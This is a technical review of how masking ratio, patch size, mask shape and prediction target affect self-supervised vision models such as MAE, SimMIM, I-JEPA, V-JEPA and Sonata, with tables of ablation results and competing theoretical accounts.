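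| Mask ratio (%) | Variance interpolated in the example (%) | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 54.6 | 83.2 |
| 30 | 57 | 61.7 | 83.4 |
| 50 | 45 | 69.9 | 84.9 |
| 60 | 37 | 71.8 | 85.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| 80 | 21 | 71.8 | 84.5 |
| 90 | 11 | 66.1 | 83.0 |

Increasing the masking ratio from 10% to 75% raised linear-probe accuracy by almost 19 points, but fine-tuned accuracy by only 1.7. Even the lowest fine-tuned accuracy exceeded the 82.5% that the same network reached when trained on labels from scratch. Low ratios therefore seem mainly to make the features harder for a linear classifier to use. The decline above 75% probably occurs because too little of the image remains visible to infer the rest. Interpolation cannot explain it, because interpolation keeps getting worse at predicting the hidden pixels as the ratio rises.

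MAE's 75% masking ratio was surprising at the time. BERT, the language model that made masked training popular, hides 15% of its input, and earlier vision models hid 20% to 50%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the difference to information density: filling in a few missing words already takes some understanding of a sentence, whereas an image is so redundant that most of it has to be hidden before the task becomes hard. Speed also favoured a high ratio. Fine-tuned accuracy was nearly flat between 40% and 80%, but because MAE's encoder processes only the visible patches, hiding three quarters of them helps make training at least three times as fast.

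The same explanation applies to video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) found that a masking ratio of 90% worked best for video. For satellite images, *WaveMAE* (2025) compared ratios of 60%, 75% and 90% and got the most consistent results at 75%.

Even when MAE masks 75% of its 14 × 14 grid of patches, about 69% of the hidden patches away from the border share an edge with a visible one. A high masking ratio reduces the share of the loss that interpolation can remove, but many pixels remain easy to fill in.

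Raising the masking ratio in the ablation makes interpolation harder, but it also gives the model more to predict. The loss covers 20 patches per image at 10% and 147 at 75%. A higher ratio also makes the encoder's input during pretraining less like the complete images it receives afterwards. Changing the size of the hidden patches at a fixed ratio is a better test, because the number of hidden pixels stays the same.

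### Patch size and distance

Xie and colleagues ran this test with SimMIM, which predicts hidden pixels with a single linear layer in place of MAE's decoder. They pretrained a Swin-B encoder, a type of transformer, for 100 epochs on ImageNet photographs of 192 × 192 pixels and hid randomly chosen squares of various sizes. Fine-tuned accuracy was as follows:

| Side of the hidden squares (pixels) | 40% hidden (%) | 60% hidden (%) | 80% hidden (%) |
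|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| 8 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
| 16 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| 32 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 |

With 40% of the image hidden, enlarging the masked squares from 4 to 32 pixels raised accuracy by one percentage point. Hiding more of the image helped when the squares were small, but with 32-pixel squares accuracy peaked at 83.0% when half the image was hidden. Hiding 20% of the image in 32-pixel squares gave 82.8%, the same as hiding 80% in 16-pixel squares. The mask ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the task is.

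Xie and colleagues combined masking ratio and masked patch size into one measure, AvgDist, which is the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. Accuracy was highest when this distance was roughly 10 to 20 pixels and fell on either side. They suggest that shorter distances teach the network too many short-range connections and that longer ones make the task too hard. They found the same pattern for species classification, object detection and segmentation.

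However, accuracy stays near its peak over a wide range of average distances. Pixels in an isolated 32-pixel masked square are on average about 6 pixels from the nearest visible pixel, yet hiding only 10% of the image in such squares still gave 82.7% accuracy. All these results lie within 1.1 points of one another. Xie and colleagues deliberately compared settings by fine-tuning, which may hide larger differences. An average also ignores how the hidden pixels are arranged. As *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) notes, MAE loses 9.6 linear-probe points when large blocks replace scattered patches at a masking ratio of 75%.

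SimMIM also shows that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to feature quality. In one example with 60% of a photograph hidden, the network restored details much better when the hidden squares were small, but encoders trained that way transferred worse. Replacing the linear layer with a much larger network reduced the reconstruction loss from 0.3743 to 0.3722, but fine-tuned accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.5%.

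Copying is easiest when the loss includes the visible pixels, because the model already has them in its input. Including them lowered SimMIM's accuracy from 82.8% to 81.7%, and He and colleagues report a drop of about half a point for MAE. Similarly, when Noroozi and Favaro removed the gaps between jigsaw tiles in earlier work, their networks solved more puzzles but learned worse features for detection.

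A test without fine-tuning found a much larger effect of patch size. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) measured k-nearest-neighbour accuracy, which classifies an image by the labels of the training images closest to it in feature space. With MAE's usual eight-layer decoder, the results on ImageNet were:

| Mask ratio (%) | Single patches (%) | Blocks of 2 × 2 (%) | Blocks of 4 × 4 (%) |
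|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 | 32.6 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| 75 | 35.3 | 54.3 | 43.3 |

The best block size is larger at the lower masking ratio, as one would expect if distance matters more than either setting alone. Segmentation scores, however, were highest with 4 × 4 blocks at both ratios, so the best distance depends on the downstream task. A deeper decoder improved accuracy as much as larger blocks did. With 32 decoder layers and single patches masked at 75%, accuracy was 55.8%, so easy interpolation alone cannot explain the low score of 35.3%. A deeper decoder had also improved MAE's linear probe accuracy.

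*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) solves a linear masked autoencoder exactly and shows how the mask ratio and patch size determine whether it captures short-range or long-range correlations. Capturing long-range correlations does not necessarily mean learning about objects, though, because a smooth gradient across a sky is also a long-range correlation.

### Variables shared across the mask

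Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, try to make that connection. They assume that hidden causes, or latent variables, generate each image in a hierarchy. Variables near the top represent content such as an object's class, and those near the bottom represent details such as texture. Each variable depends on its parents and some independent noise:

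$$z_i = g_i(\mathrm{Pa}(z_i), \varepsilon_i), \qquad x_j = g_j(\mathrm{Pa}(x_j), \varepsilon_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is a latent variable, $x_j$ a group of pixels, $\mathrm{Pa}$ the parents and $\varepsilon$ the noise. Pixels never influence one another directly. Every mask has a unique smallest set of latent variables, $c$, that accounts for all the dependence between the hidden and visible parts (Theorem 1). Under further assumptions about the networks, an MAE that reaches the optimum learns exactly the information in $c$ (Theorem 2).

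The mask determines $c$. Suppose, for example, that a "dog" variable generates a head variable and a body variable, each of which generates four patches. If the mask hides one head patch, the other head patches are visible and share the head variable with it, so $c$ is the head variable. If the mask hides the whole head and leaves the whole body visible, only the dog variable links the two, so $c$ is "dog". If the mask hides everything except one body patch, $c$ is the body variable, because all the information that patch carries about the rest of the dog passes through the body variable. Very low and very high masking ratios therefore both lead to low-level variables.

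In this example, a random mask seldom reaches the top of the hierarchy. Of the 70 ways to hide four of the eight patches, only two separate the head from the body. For the other 68, $c$ consists of the head and body variables. A deeper hierarchy has more intermediate levels, but the theory still does not establish that a random 75% mask recovers object classes. Kong and colleagues conclude that random masking makes high-level variables hard to learn without knowledge of the hierarchy.

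Another limitation is the assumption that the functions $g$ are invertible, which means that the head variable determines the dog variable. An encoder that recovers the head variable has therefore lost no information about the class, although a linear probe may be unable to extract it. On this reading, the theory is about how features are represented rather than which information is missing.

Kong and colleagues tested their predictions by pretraining MAEs with a smaller encoder, ViT-Base, on ImageNet. Shape bias measures how much a network relies on shape rather than texture when it classifies an image.

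| Mask ratio (%) | Linear probe (%) | Shape bias | COCO detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5 | 0.14 | 30.5 |
| 25 | 53.6 | 0.25 | 32.4 |
| 50 | 60.1 | 0.25 | 34.9 |
| 75 | 67.4 | 0.26 | 39.7 |
| 90 | 63.0 | 0.20 | 37.2 |

All three measures are lower at the extremes than at 75%, as predicted, but the encoder trained at 90% did far better than the one trained at 10% and was closer to the best. Shape bias, the most direct test of whether an encoder relies on high-level features, hardly changed between 25% and 75%, while probe accuracy rose by almost 14 points. Greater reliance on shape therefore cannot explain most of that improvement.

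The results for patch size don't show the predicted decline either. At a masking ratio of 75%, linear-probe accuracy rose from 62.6% with hidden squares of 8 pixels to 69.0% with 16 and 73.3% with 32. Kong and colleagues write that accuracy falls sharply at 32 pixels, but their table shows it rising. Squares larger than 32 pixels might still have lowered accuracy.

They also suggest, but did not test, excluding hidden pixels near the visible region from the loss. Those pixels are the easiest to restore from their neighbours, so excluding them would target interpolation directly.

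### Bias and variance

*Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (Dong, Wang and Kluger, 2025) offers a rival account that does not assume a hierarchy of causes. It reduces masked prediction to linear regression, where the model predicts one feature from $d$ others using $n$ samples. With mask ratio $p$, the feature is a target in about $pn$ of the samples, and each of the other features is hidden in a fraction $p$ of those. If many solutions fit the training data equally well, the model uses the one with the smallest coefficients. Risk here means the model's squared error on new inputs with nothing hidden, measured against the noise-free value.

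Suppose the input features are independent. Let $\gamma = d/n$, and let $\kappa$ be the variance of the noise relative to the squared length of the true coefficient vector. For $\gamma > p$, the risk divided by that of always predicting zero is

$$1 - \frac{p}{\gamma} + \frac{p(p+\kappa)}{(1-p)(\gamma-p)}$$

With $\gamma = 5$ and $\kappa = 0.04$, the lowest value is about 0.97, at a ratio of about 0.26. Even the best mask barely improves on predicting zero, because no feature contains information about any other.

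The result changes when the features share a common factor, as neighbouring pixels do. With fewer samples than features, choosing the smallest coefficients makes the predictions too weak, a form of bias. Masking partly counteracts this because a visible feature must replace hidden features that share its factor, so its coefficient grows. At some masking ratio the two effects nearly cancel. Above that ratio the coefficients become too large, and masking also adds variance. The stronger the shared factor, the higher the best ratio.

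This predicts that masking helps only when a model has enough parameters to fit its training data in many ways, and that the best masking ratio depends on the model's size and the downstream task. Dong and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST digits and found that masking reduced the linear probe's errors only in those with enough parameters. In convolutional networks trained on photographs of faces, the best ratio rose from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8 as base channels increased from 8 to 16 to 32. They also cite earlier tests of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, in which larger versions did best at higher ratios and the best ratio varied between tasks. The difference between 15% for text and 75% for images may therefore be partly due to the models rather than the data.

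Because different ratios favour features of different strength, Dong and colleagues propose drawing the ratio at random during training instead of fixing it. They call the method R²MAE. On ImageNet they drew ratios between 60% and 90%, pretrained a ViT-Base encoder for 150 epochs and fine-tuned it:

| Mask ratio | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 81.80 |
| Fixed at 75% | 81.97 |
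| Fixed at 90% | 81.20 |
| Falling from 90% to 60% | 81.97 |
| Random between 0% and 100% | 81.02 |
| Random between 60% and 90% (R²MAE) | 82.00 |

The gain over a fixed 75% masking ratio is 0.03 points, or 15 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which is too small to be evidence of better image features. The method helped more on biological data. A precision–recall score for predicting which regulatory changes to DNA cause disease rose from 0.134 with the best fixed ratio to 0.148. On measurements of gene activity in single brain cells, the average score over several tasks rose from 0.667 to 0.697.

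### Where the accounts disagree

Both theories predict that accuracy peaks at an intermediate masking ratio, so He and colleagues' ablation does not favour either one. In Kong and colleagues' theory, the peak depends on the structure of the image and the mask, not on the size of the network. Dong and colleagues regard the dependence on model size as the strongest evidence for their view, because explanations based only on the training data do not predict it. Their results show that such explanations are incomplete. But Kong and colleagues' hierarchy of variables could still be correct, because their theorems describe an MAE that has reached its optimum, and a small network may not reach it.

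For photographs, the dependence on encoder size is not yet visible. Linear-probe accuracy peaked at a masking ratio of 75% for both He and colleagues' ViT-Large and Kong and colleagues' smaller ViT-Base. But Kong and colleagues tested no ratio between 50% and 75% or between 75% and 90%, so a moderate shift would not have shown up. Training both encoders for the same number of epochs at closely spaced ratios would test this directly.

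The regression account omits patch size and distance, where the evidence on neighbouring patches is strongest. It hides each feature independently, so its formulas include neither and do not explain why 32-pixel squares should work better than 4-pixel squares at the same masking ratio. Kong and colleagues' theory addresses this, because a larger square is more likely to hide everything that a low-level variable generates.

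The best masking ratio also depends on which parts of an image the mask hides. On chest CT scans, *Mask What Matters* (2025) used text descriptions to choose which regions to hide and reached an accuracy of 96.8% with 40% of the image hidden. SparK, a masked model without such guidance, did best with 70% hidden and scored 2.4 points lower.

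## Which mask shapes remove the answer

A mask can hide patches that are scattered across an image or grouped into blocks. MAE learns better features when the hidden patches are scattered, while I-JEPA does best with blocks and learns very little from scattered patches.

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, Duval and colleagues, 2023) introduced I-JEPA, which predicts feature vectors instead of pixels. One network, the target encoder, processes the whole image and produces a vector for each patch. The method picks four blocks as targets, each covering 15% to 20% of the image. A second network, the context encoder, receives a large region of the image with the four blocks cut out. A small predictor network uses the context encoder's output to estimate the target encoder's vectors at the hidden positions, and the loss is the squared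 distance between the estimated and actual vectors. Gradient descent trains the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights are a slow running average of the context encoder's, as in BYOL.

I-JEPA, which predicts four target blocks, reached 54.2% accuracy with a linear probe trained on 1% of ImageNet's labels. Accuracy was 17.6% when the targets were random patches covering 60% of the image, and 20.2% when they formed a single block of that size. Modest changes to the four blocks also lowered accuracy sharply, to 38.9% when each block covered 20% to 25% of the image and to 9.0% when there was one target block instead of four.

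MAE, by contrast, works better with scattered patches than with blocks. At its usual masking ratio of 75%, switching to blocks lowers linear-probe accuracy by 9.6 points, though blocks that hide only 50% come within 1.2 points of its best result. A regular grid that leaves one patch in every four visible produces sharper reconstructions and a lower training loss than random patches, but accuracy is 7.5 points lower. At the same 75% ratio, then, blocks make the task too hard for MAE and the grid makes it too easy.

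### What a hole hides

Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar propose an explanation in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026). They treat masking as a linear measurement. If $x$ lists all the pixel values of an image, the context encoder receives $y = P_C x$, where $P_C$ keeps only the pixels of the visible patches $C$.

To work out what is lost, they write the image as a sum of wavelets. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, comes from replacing each 2 × 2 group of pixels with its average and three differences, then doing the same to the averages, and so on. Each difference measures the strength of one atom, a light-and-dark pattern that fills a square of 2, 4, 8 or more pixels on a side and is zero outside it. If the square of an atom $\psi$ lies entirely inside the hole, then

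$$P_C(x + c\,\psi) = P_C\,x \quad \text{for every } c$$

The visible pixels do not determine the strength of a pattern that lies entirely inside the mask, because they stay the same however strong it is. If the pattern extends past the edge of the mask, it affects some of the visible pixels.

Masks that hide the same number of pixels remove the same number of dimensions, but their shape determines which atoms disappear. An atom 64 pixels wide disappears only if the hole contains a square of that size. Losing coarse atoms matters because they account for most of the contrast in photographs. In 512 ImageNet images, atoms of 32, 64 and 128 pixels carried 16.6%, 20.8% and 32.3% of the detail energy (the sum of the squared strengths of all the atoms).

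Xie and Alanwar turn this into a score that needs only the mask. For each of the three sizes, they slide a square window over the grid of patches and compute

$$\nu = \sum_{s \in \{32,\,64,\,128\}} w_s \, \frac{\text{windows of size } s \text{ that touch a target and contain no visible patch}}{\text{windows of size } s \text{ that touch a target}}$$

The weights $w_s$ are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.46, in proportion to the energies above. Atoms of 16 pixels or less fit inside a single patch, so every mask hides them and the score leaves them out.

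Take the usual grid of 14 × 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and hide a block seven patches high and eight wide in the middle. Everything else stays visible. A 32-pixel window covers 2 × 2 patches, and it fits inside the block in 6 × 7 = 42 positions. The other sizes follow in the same way:

| Window (pixels) | Touching the block | Entirely hidden | Hidden share (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
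| 32 | 72 | 42 | 58 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 110 | 20 | 18 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

The score is 0.24 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.19. Hiding the same 56 patches as four separate horizontal strips, each one patch high and as wide as the image, gives a score of 0 because no strip contains even a 2 × 2 window. Each strip is as connected as a block, but it is too shallow to hide anything coarse.

When the masked patches are scattered, the score depends on how often neighbouring patches are hidden together. If 60% of patches are masked at random, a 2 × 2 window is entirely hidden with probability $0.6^4 = 0.13$ and a 4 × 4 window is almost never entirely hidden, so the score is about 0.03. With MAE's random masks, the score rises from 0.015 at a masking ratio of 50% to 0.078 at 75% and 0.212 at 90%. MAE's regular grid hides 75% of the image but scores 0, because every 2 × 2 window contains a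 visible patch. This is consistent with the sharp reconstructions and weaker features that grid masking produces.

A fully hidden atom may still be predictable, because the patterns in a photograph are related. Xie and Alanwar therefore compared total-variation inpainting, a standard method that fills holes as smoothly as possible, with an idealised method that is given every atom except the fully hidden ones, which it sets to zero. On 96 photographs, inpainting did worse than the idealised method for every mask shape, so smoothness alone did not make up for the missing atoms. A trained network can do better by using what it has learned about objects, which pretraining is meant to encourage.

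### Targets that drift towards the shortcut

Scattered masks are much worse for I-JEPA than for MAE, and Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the source of the targets. Losing coarse content makes a target harder to predict, but it doesn't explain this difference.

Let $f$ be the context encoder, $x_C$ the visible patches and $t$ the target vectors. For a squared-error loss, the best predictor outputs the average of $t$ given the encoder's output, and the remaining loss satisfies

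$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[\,t \mid f(x_C)\,] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[\,t \mid x_C\,]$$

The right-hand side is the lowest loss any encoder could reach for those targets. If local colours alone predict $t$ almost as well as the full context does, an encoder that represents only local colours is close to optimal, and learning about objects would barely reduce the loss.

MAE's targets are pixels, which stay fixed throughout training, while I-JEPA's targets change with the encoder. Suppose that early in training the context encoder represents little more than the average colour of each patch. The target encoder is a running average of the context encoder, so it soon does the same. Under a scattered mask, the visible neighbours of a hidden patch reveal its colour, so the loss is low and both encoders change little. In the middle of a large masked block, the colour is much harder to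 infer, and the loss stays high until the context encoder learns features that can be predicted from further away, such as the kind of object the block belongs to. The targets then represent those features too.

This argument explains the failure of scattered masks better than the success of block masks. With any mask, an encoder can make its targets perfectly predictable by giving every patch the same vector. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their theory does not explain why training with blocks finds useful features instead of this collapsed solution. They attribute this to the running average and the separate predictor, both inherited from BYOL. Their averaged results exclude three runs that did collapse.

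### Strips, scattered patches and blocks

Their main experiment compares eight mask shapes. They pretrained small I-JEPA models on ImageNet-100 for 300 epochs, using two random seeds per configuration. In every configuration, 92 of the 196 patches were targets and 76 were visible. The remaining 28 were neither, which is why even strips score slightly above zero. They then trained the same encoders with the same masks to predict pixels.

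| Mask | Score $\nu$ | I-JEPA, linear probe (%) | Pixel target, linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips | 0.02 | 40.3 | 52.9 |
| Evenly dispersed patches | 0.02 | 42.0 | 53.1 |
| Random patches | 0.03 | 40.8 | 55.1 |
| Twelve blocks | 0.10 | 49.1 | 59.2 |
| Four blocks | 0.18 | 64.3 | 59.8 |
| Two blocks | 0.26 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| Quadrants | 0.31 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| One block | 0.35 | 62.9 | 58.3 |

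Strips are the most informative case because they match the blocks in area and connectedness but are shallower. I-JEPA did no better with strips than with random patches, and 24 points worse than with four blocks. Total-variation inpainting also restored strips and random patches about equally well, and blocks much less accurately. The depth of the hole explains the difference, as the wavelet argument predicts.

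The masks also changed what information the features contained. Xie and Alanwar fitted a linear model that predicts a patch's own pixels, at reduced resolution, from its feature vector. After 100 epochs, random and four-block masks gave similar accuracy, at 20.0 and 20.8 decibels, where higher means closer to the original. By the end of training, random masks were at 20.3 and four blocks had dropped to 18.7. The block-trained encoder had lost pixel detail while becoming better at recognising objects. Strips ended at a similar 18.9 decibels but without any gain in recognition, which the theory does not explain.

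Mask shape mattered much less when the models predicted pixels. Results for the eight shapes spanned 6.8 points with pixel targets and 25.1 with I-JEPA's targets. Pixel targets gave better results than I-JEPA's for shallow masks and worse results for deep ones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the pixel models also used MAE's optimiser settings and had no running average.

These results partly resolve the puzzle about MAE. With 92 targets, pixel prediction did better with four blocks than with random patches, so MAE's better results with scattered patches do not extend to pixel targets in general. When 75% of the image is masked, random patches already leave some deeper holes, while large blocks put much of the image far from any visible patch. But MAE's poor result with blocks at that ratio shows that shape can still matter a great deal when the target is fixed.

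### Freezing the target

Xie and Alanwar ran a cleaner test that keeps I-JEPA's method but stops the targets from changing. They froze the target encoder from a finished four-block run and trained new context encoders from scratch to predict its vectors. If scattered masks fail because the targets drift towards low-level features, freezing good targets should close most of the gap. Before training, they decided that a gap of at most 8 points would support this explanation and one of 15 or more would count against it.

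| Target encoder | Random patches (%) | Four blocks (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 42.1 | 61.2 | 19.1 |
| Frozen | 67.3 | 68.8 | 1.5 |

The gap nearly vanished, even though the model with random masks still had the easier task and ended with a lower loss. Block masks therefore don't work by making the prediction task harder. With two seeds for each frozen-target result, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is −3.9 to 6.9 points. The higher accuracy in the second row doesn't show that frozen targets are better in general, because the frozen encoder had already been trained for 300 epochs.

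That encoder was also trained with block masks, so its features already captured much about objects. A frozen encoder with low-level features would be a stronger test. If the account is right, targets from such an encoder would again be easy to infer from neighbouring patches, and part of the gap between random and block masks should return.

In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained target encoders on video to reconstruct pixels, using random masks for one and large block masks for another. They froze each target encoder and trained a second encoder to predict its features. The second encoder did much better than its target in every case, and best when the target had been trained with block masks. Training a target encoder to reconstruct pixels therefore does not prevent a better encoder from learning from it. However, the ablation varied only the masks used to train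 the target encoder, so it does not show what would happen if the second encoder had to learn from scattered masks.

Drifting targets may also explain why mixing masks works badly. When Xie and Alanwar masked random patches in a quarter of the images and four blocks in the rest, accuracy was 52.8%, below the 58.4% expected from a weighted average of the results for each mask alone. They suggest that the easier, randomly masked images pull the shared target encoder towards low-level features, which then become the targets for the harder, block-masked images too. They did not test this directly by repeating the experiment with a frozen target.

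### Keeping visible patches within reach

Hiding more coarse content helps only up to a point. Masking quadrants hides more of it than masking two blocks, but gave 57.0% instead of 65.3%. Xie and Alanwar therefore add a second condition, that enough targets have visible context nearby, because they argue that prediction otherwise becomes guessing. For images, they measure this as reach, the share of target patches with at least one visible patch among their eight neighbours.

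The first condition concerns the total amount of lost content as well as the fraction. One block of 40 patches and four blocks totalling 92 patches have almost the same score, 0.184 and 0.180, but I-JEPA's accuracy was 46.6% with the first and 64.3% with the second. Multiplying the score by the number of target patches gives 7.4 and 16.6, which fits the results better. Adding visible patches can lower accuracy by making holes shallower. With four small blocks covering 40 patches, reducing the visible patches from 128 to 76 raised accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%.

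Seven of the 22 configurations hid enough content (an amount of at least 13.5) and had enough reach (at least 0.35), and these averaged 63.5%. Twelve had enough reach but hid too little content, and averaged 46.3%. Only three hid enough content but had too little reach, and they averaged 59.6%. The evidence for the reach condition is therefore a difference of about four points, based on three configurations. Xie and Alanwar also chose both thresholds after seeing the results. On images, one quantity falls almost exactly as the other rises (rank correlation −0.995), so the data could equally describe a single quantity with a best value in the middle.

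SimMIM's average distance to the nearest visible pixel ranks the 22 configurations as well as $\nu$ does. To distinguish the effects of the two measures, Xie and Alanwar built two large sets of four-block masks with almost the same average distance and the same largest hidden square, but with average $\nu$ of 0.154 and 0.197. They predicted that the set with higher $\nu$ would have an advantage of three to four points. Its accuracy was 7.4 points higher, at 64.1% compared with 56.7%. This is good evidence that average distance misses something, though the lower figure comes from only two runs because the third collapsed. The sets also differed slightly in reach, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from coarse content itself.

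In a related test, they drew 16 random placements of the four blocks for every image and kept either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring placements gave better features in all five pairs of runs, by 6.5 points on average. Most of this gap arose because the lowest-scoring placements did worse than ordinary random placement. The highest-scoring ones beat random placement by only 0.4 points on one type of hardware and 2.5 on another. Selecting masks by score is therefore more useful for avoiding bad masks than for improving on I-JEPA's blocks.

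All these experiments used a small encoder and 100 classes. Changing only the type of graphics processor shifted accuracy by up to four points, so Xie and Alanwar compared image results only within one type. They did not trace the cause. The 24-point difference between strips and blocks is much larger than this variation, but rankings based on smaller differences are less certain.

The code that draws the masks can also affect published comparisons. The public I-JEPA code cuts every mask in a batch to the length of the shortest one, always dropping patches from the bottom of the image. In batches of 256, this reduced the average number of visible patches from 80 to 48. Part of I-JEPA's sensitivity to block size may therefore come from changes in how much of the image is visible.

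### Leakage between video frames

If a region of a video is hidden in only one frame, a model can often copy it from the next, however large the region is. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent this in V-JEPA, the video version of I-JEPA, by hiding the same blocks in every frame of a clip. It compared these blocks with random tubes, which hide scattered patches at the same positions in every frame. On Kinetics-400, a benchmark of human actions, a small classifier on the frozen features reached 72.9% with blocks and 51.5% with random tubes. Both masks hide the same positions throughout the clip, so doing that was not enough on its own.

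Xie and Alanwar trained small V-JEPA-style models on UCF101, another collection of human actions, and varied how deep the holes were in space and time. To measure leakage, they filled each hole by copying from the nearest frame where the region was visible and inpainting whatever was left. The table gives the accuracy of this filling when half the clip was hidden, followed by linear-probe results at two mask ratios:

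| Mask | Filling accuracy at 50% (decibels) | Linear probe, 50% hidden (%) | Linear probe, 90% hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same four blocks in every frame | 17.1 | 41.7 | 36.2 |
| Different blocks in each frame | 17.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Random patches | 17.9 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Whole frames | 18.9 | 33.7 | 31.3 |

Masks that hide whole frames are the video equivalent of strips. The frames on either side reveal what a hidden frame contains, and these masks produced the worst features at both masking ratios. With half the clip hidden, the masks easiest to fill by copying gave the worst features. This ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, because only four masks were tested and the first three results lie within the variation between seeds.

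At 90% masking, the order changed. Almost every mask removed plenty of content, and accuracy fell as more targets lay three or more grid steps from any visible patch. V-JEPA's own blocks put 55% of targets that far away and gave 36.0% accuracy. Xie and Alanwar then revealed 100 randomly chosen patches inside those blocks, about one in twelve of the patches there. This left almost no target that far from visible context, and accuracy rose to 48.7%. Hiding 100 more patches outside the blocks lowered accuracy to 33.7%. This is stronger evidence for the second condition than anything in the image experiments, because revealing a few patches improved accuracy by almost 13 points.

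The two studies disagree about V-JEPA's blocks. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, random tubes reached 37.5%, slightly more than the blocks, but in Bardes and colleagues' experiments, blocks scored more than 21 points higher than random tubes. Bardes and colleagues used a much larger encoder and about 900,000 videos. A larger model might predict across distances that are too great for a small one, in which case revealing patches inside the blocks would help it less. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating Xie and Alanwar's experiment at V-JEPA's scale.

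### Sound spectrograms

The account fails for sound. Xie and Alanwar trained the same kind of model on spectrograms, images that show the strength of each frequency over time, and tested it on a set of environmental sounds. Accuracy was 64.3% with random patches masked and 52.6% with four blocks masked, the reverse of the result for photographs. Across eight mask shapes, the share of energy in fully hidden atoms was almost unrelated to accuracy.

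They attribute this to the structure of spectrograms. About 71% of the energy in the coarse detail was in patterns that are long in time and span all frequencies, and copying along the time axis restores much of that content under any of the masks. The mask shapes therefore differed little in how much they hid, so something else must explain which worked best. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap of almost 12 points between random patches and blocks is a reason for caution about using image masks on other kinds of data.

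### Coordinates that no mask hides

In three-dimensional scans, the answer can leak through information that the mask never covers. A scan of a room is usually a point cloud, a list of points with coordinates and other properties such as colour. The coordinates describe the shape of the scene, whereas the pixel positions in a photograph form the same grid whatever the scene. A network needs the coordinates to determine which points are neighbours, so a mask can remove a point's colour but not its location.

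Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025), in *Sonata*, call the result the geometric shortcut. They noticed that the loss of earlier self-supervised methods fell quickly to a low level at the start of training, which suggested that the task was too easy. They then picked a point on a sofa arm and looked for points with similar features. One earlier method matched it to points on surfaces facing the same way and another to points at the same height, so neither grouped sofa arms together.

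These examples are only illustrations, but linear probes support them. Wu and colleagues tested how well frozen features identify the type of object each point belongs to in ScanNet, a set of indoor scans. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 20 object types. The best earlier self-supervised method, Masked Scene Contrast, scored 21.8%, while DINOv2 image features projected onto the same points scored 63.1%.

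Sonata trains a student network, which sees only small crops or masked versions of a scan, to match the features that a slowly averaged teacher produces for the same points. Removing the decoder helped most. Earlier networks merged points into coarser groups, then used a decoder to return to the original resolution, where the exact coordinates again provided detailed local geometry. Applying the loss to the coarse groups instead raised the linear-probe score from 20.7% to 60.4%. This change also increased the features per point from 96 to 512, so the gain may not come from hiding the geometry alone.

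The other changes make coordinates less reliable or postpone the hardest tasks. Sonata adds stronger random noise to the positions of masked points, because those points have no other features for the network to use. It also starts with small masks that hide 30% of the scan, then enlarges them and raises the hidden share to 70% over the first 5% of training. Wu and colleagues reason that a network given large masks from the start is more likely to rely on coordinates. They also found that features should not be left too coarse, because bringing them partway back towards the original resolution helped the network combine detail with context, even though it increased the risk of the shortcut.

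With these changes, plus a larger network and about 140,000 scans, the linear-probe score reached 72.5%. The improvement looks far smaller when the whole network is fine-tuned on ScanNet's labels. Masked Scene Contrast then scored 78.2% and Sonata 79.4%, compared with 77.6% for a network without pretraining. Pretraining helped much more with only 1% of the labelled scans, where fine-tuned Sonata scored 45.3%, compared with 25.8% without pretraining.

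## Pixels or learned features as the prediction target

Changing what a network must predict, like changing the mask, can stop it from filling holes by interpolation. If the target leaves out smooth colour, continuing the surrounding colours into the hole no longer lowers the loss. In Xie and Alanwar's comparison of pixel, moving and frozen targets, scattered masks did far more harm with some targets than with others, which suggests that the choice of target matters.

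### What squared error rewards

Suppose the content of a hidden region consists of uncorrelated components, such as its overall brightness, a gradual change from left to right and various finer patterns. If component $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and the network predicts a share $R_i^2$ of it, the squared error is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(1 - R_i^2)$$

Suppose brightness has a variance of 100 and the pattern that marks an animal's outline has a variance of 1. Predicting the outline perfectly then lowers the loss by 1, the same amount as explaining one more percentage point of the variance in brightness.

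Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that reconstruction produces weak features for recognition. They start with a linear autoencoder, which compresses an image into $K$ numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The reconstruction is most accurate when these numbers are the image's coordinates along the $K$ directions in pixel space in which the dataset varies most, whether or not those directions separate the classes.

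To test how useful these directions are for classifying images, they projected the images of TinyImageNet, small photographs in 200 classes, onto some of the directions and trained a classifier on the projections. Test accuracy was 45% with the highest-variance directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which explain 20%.

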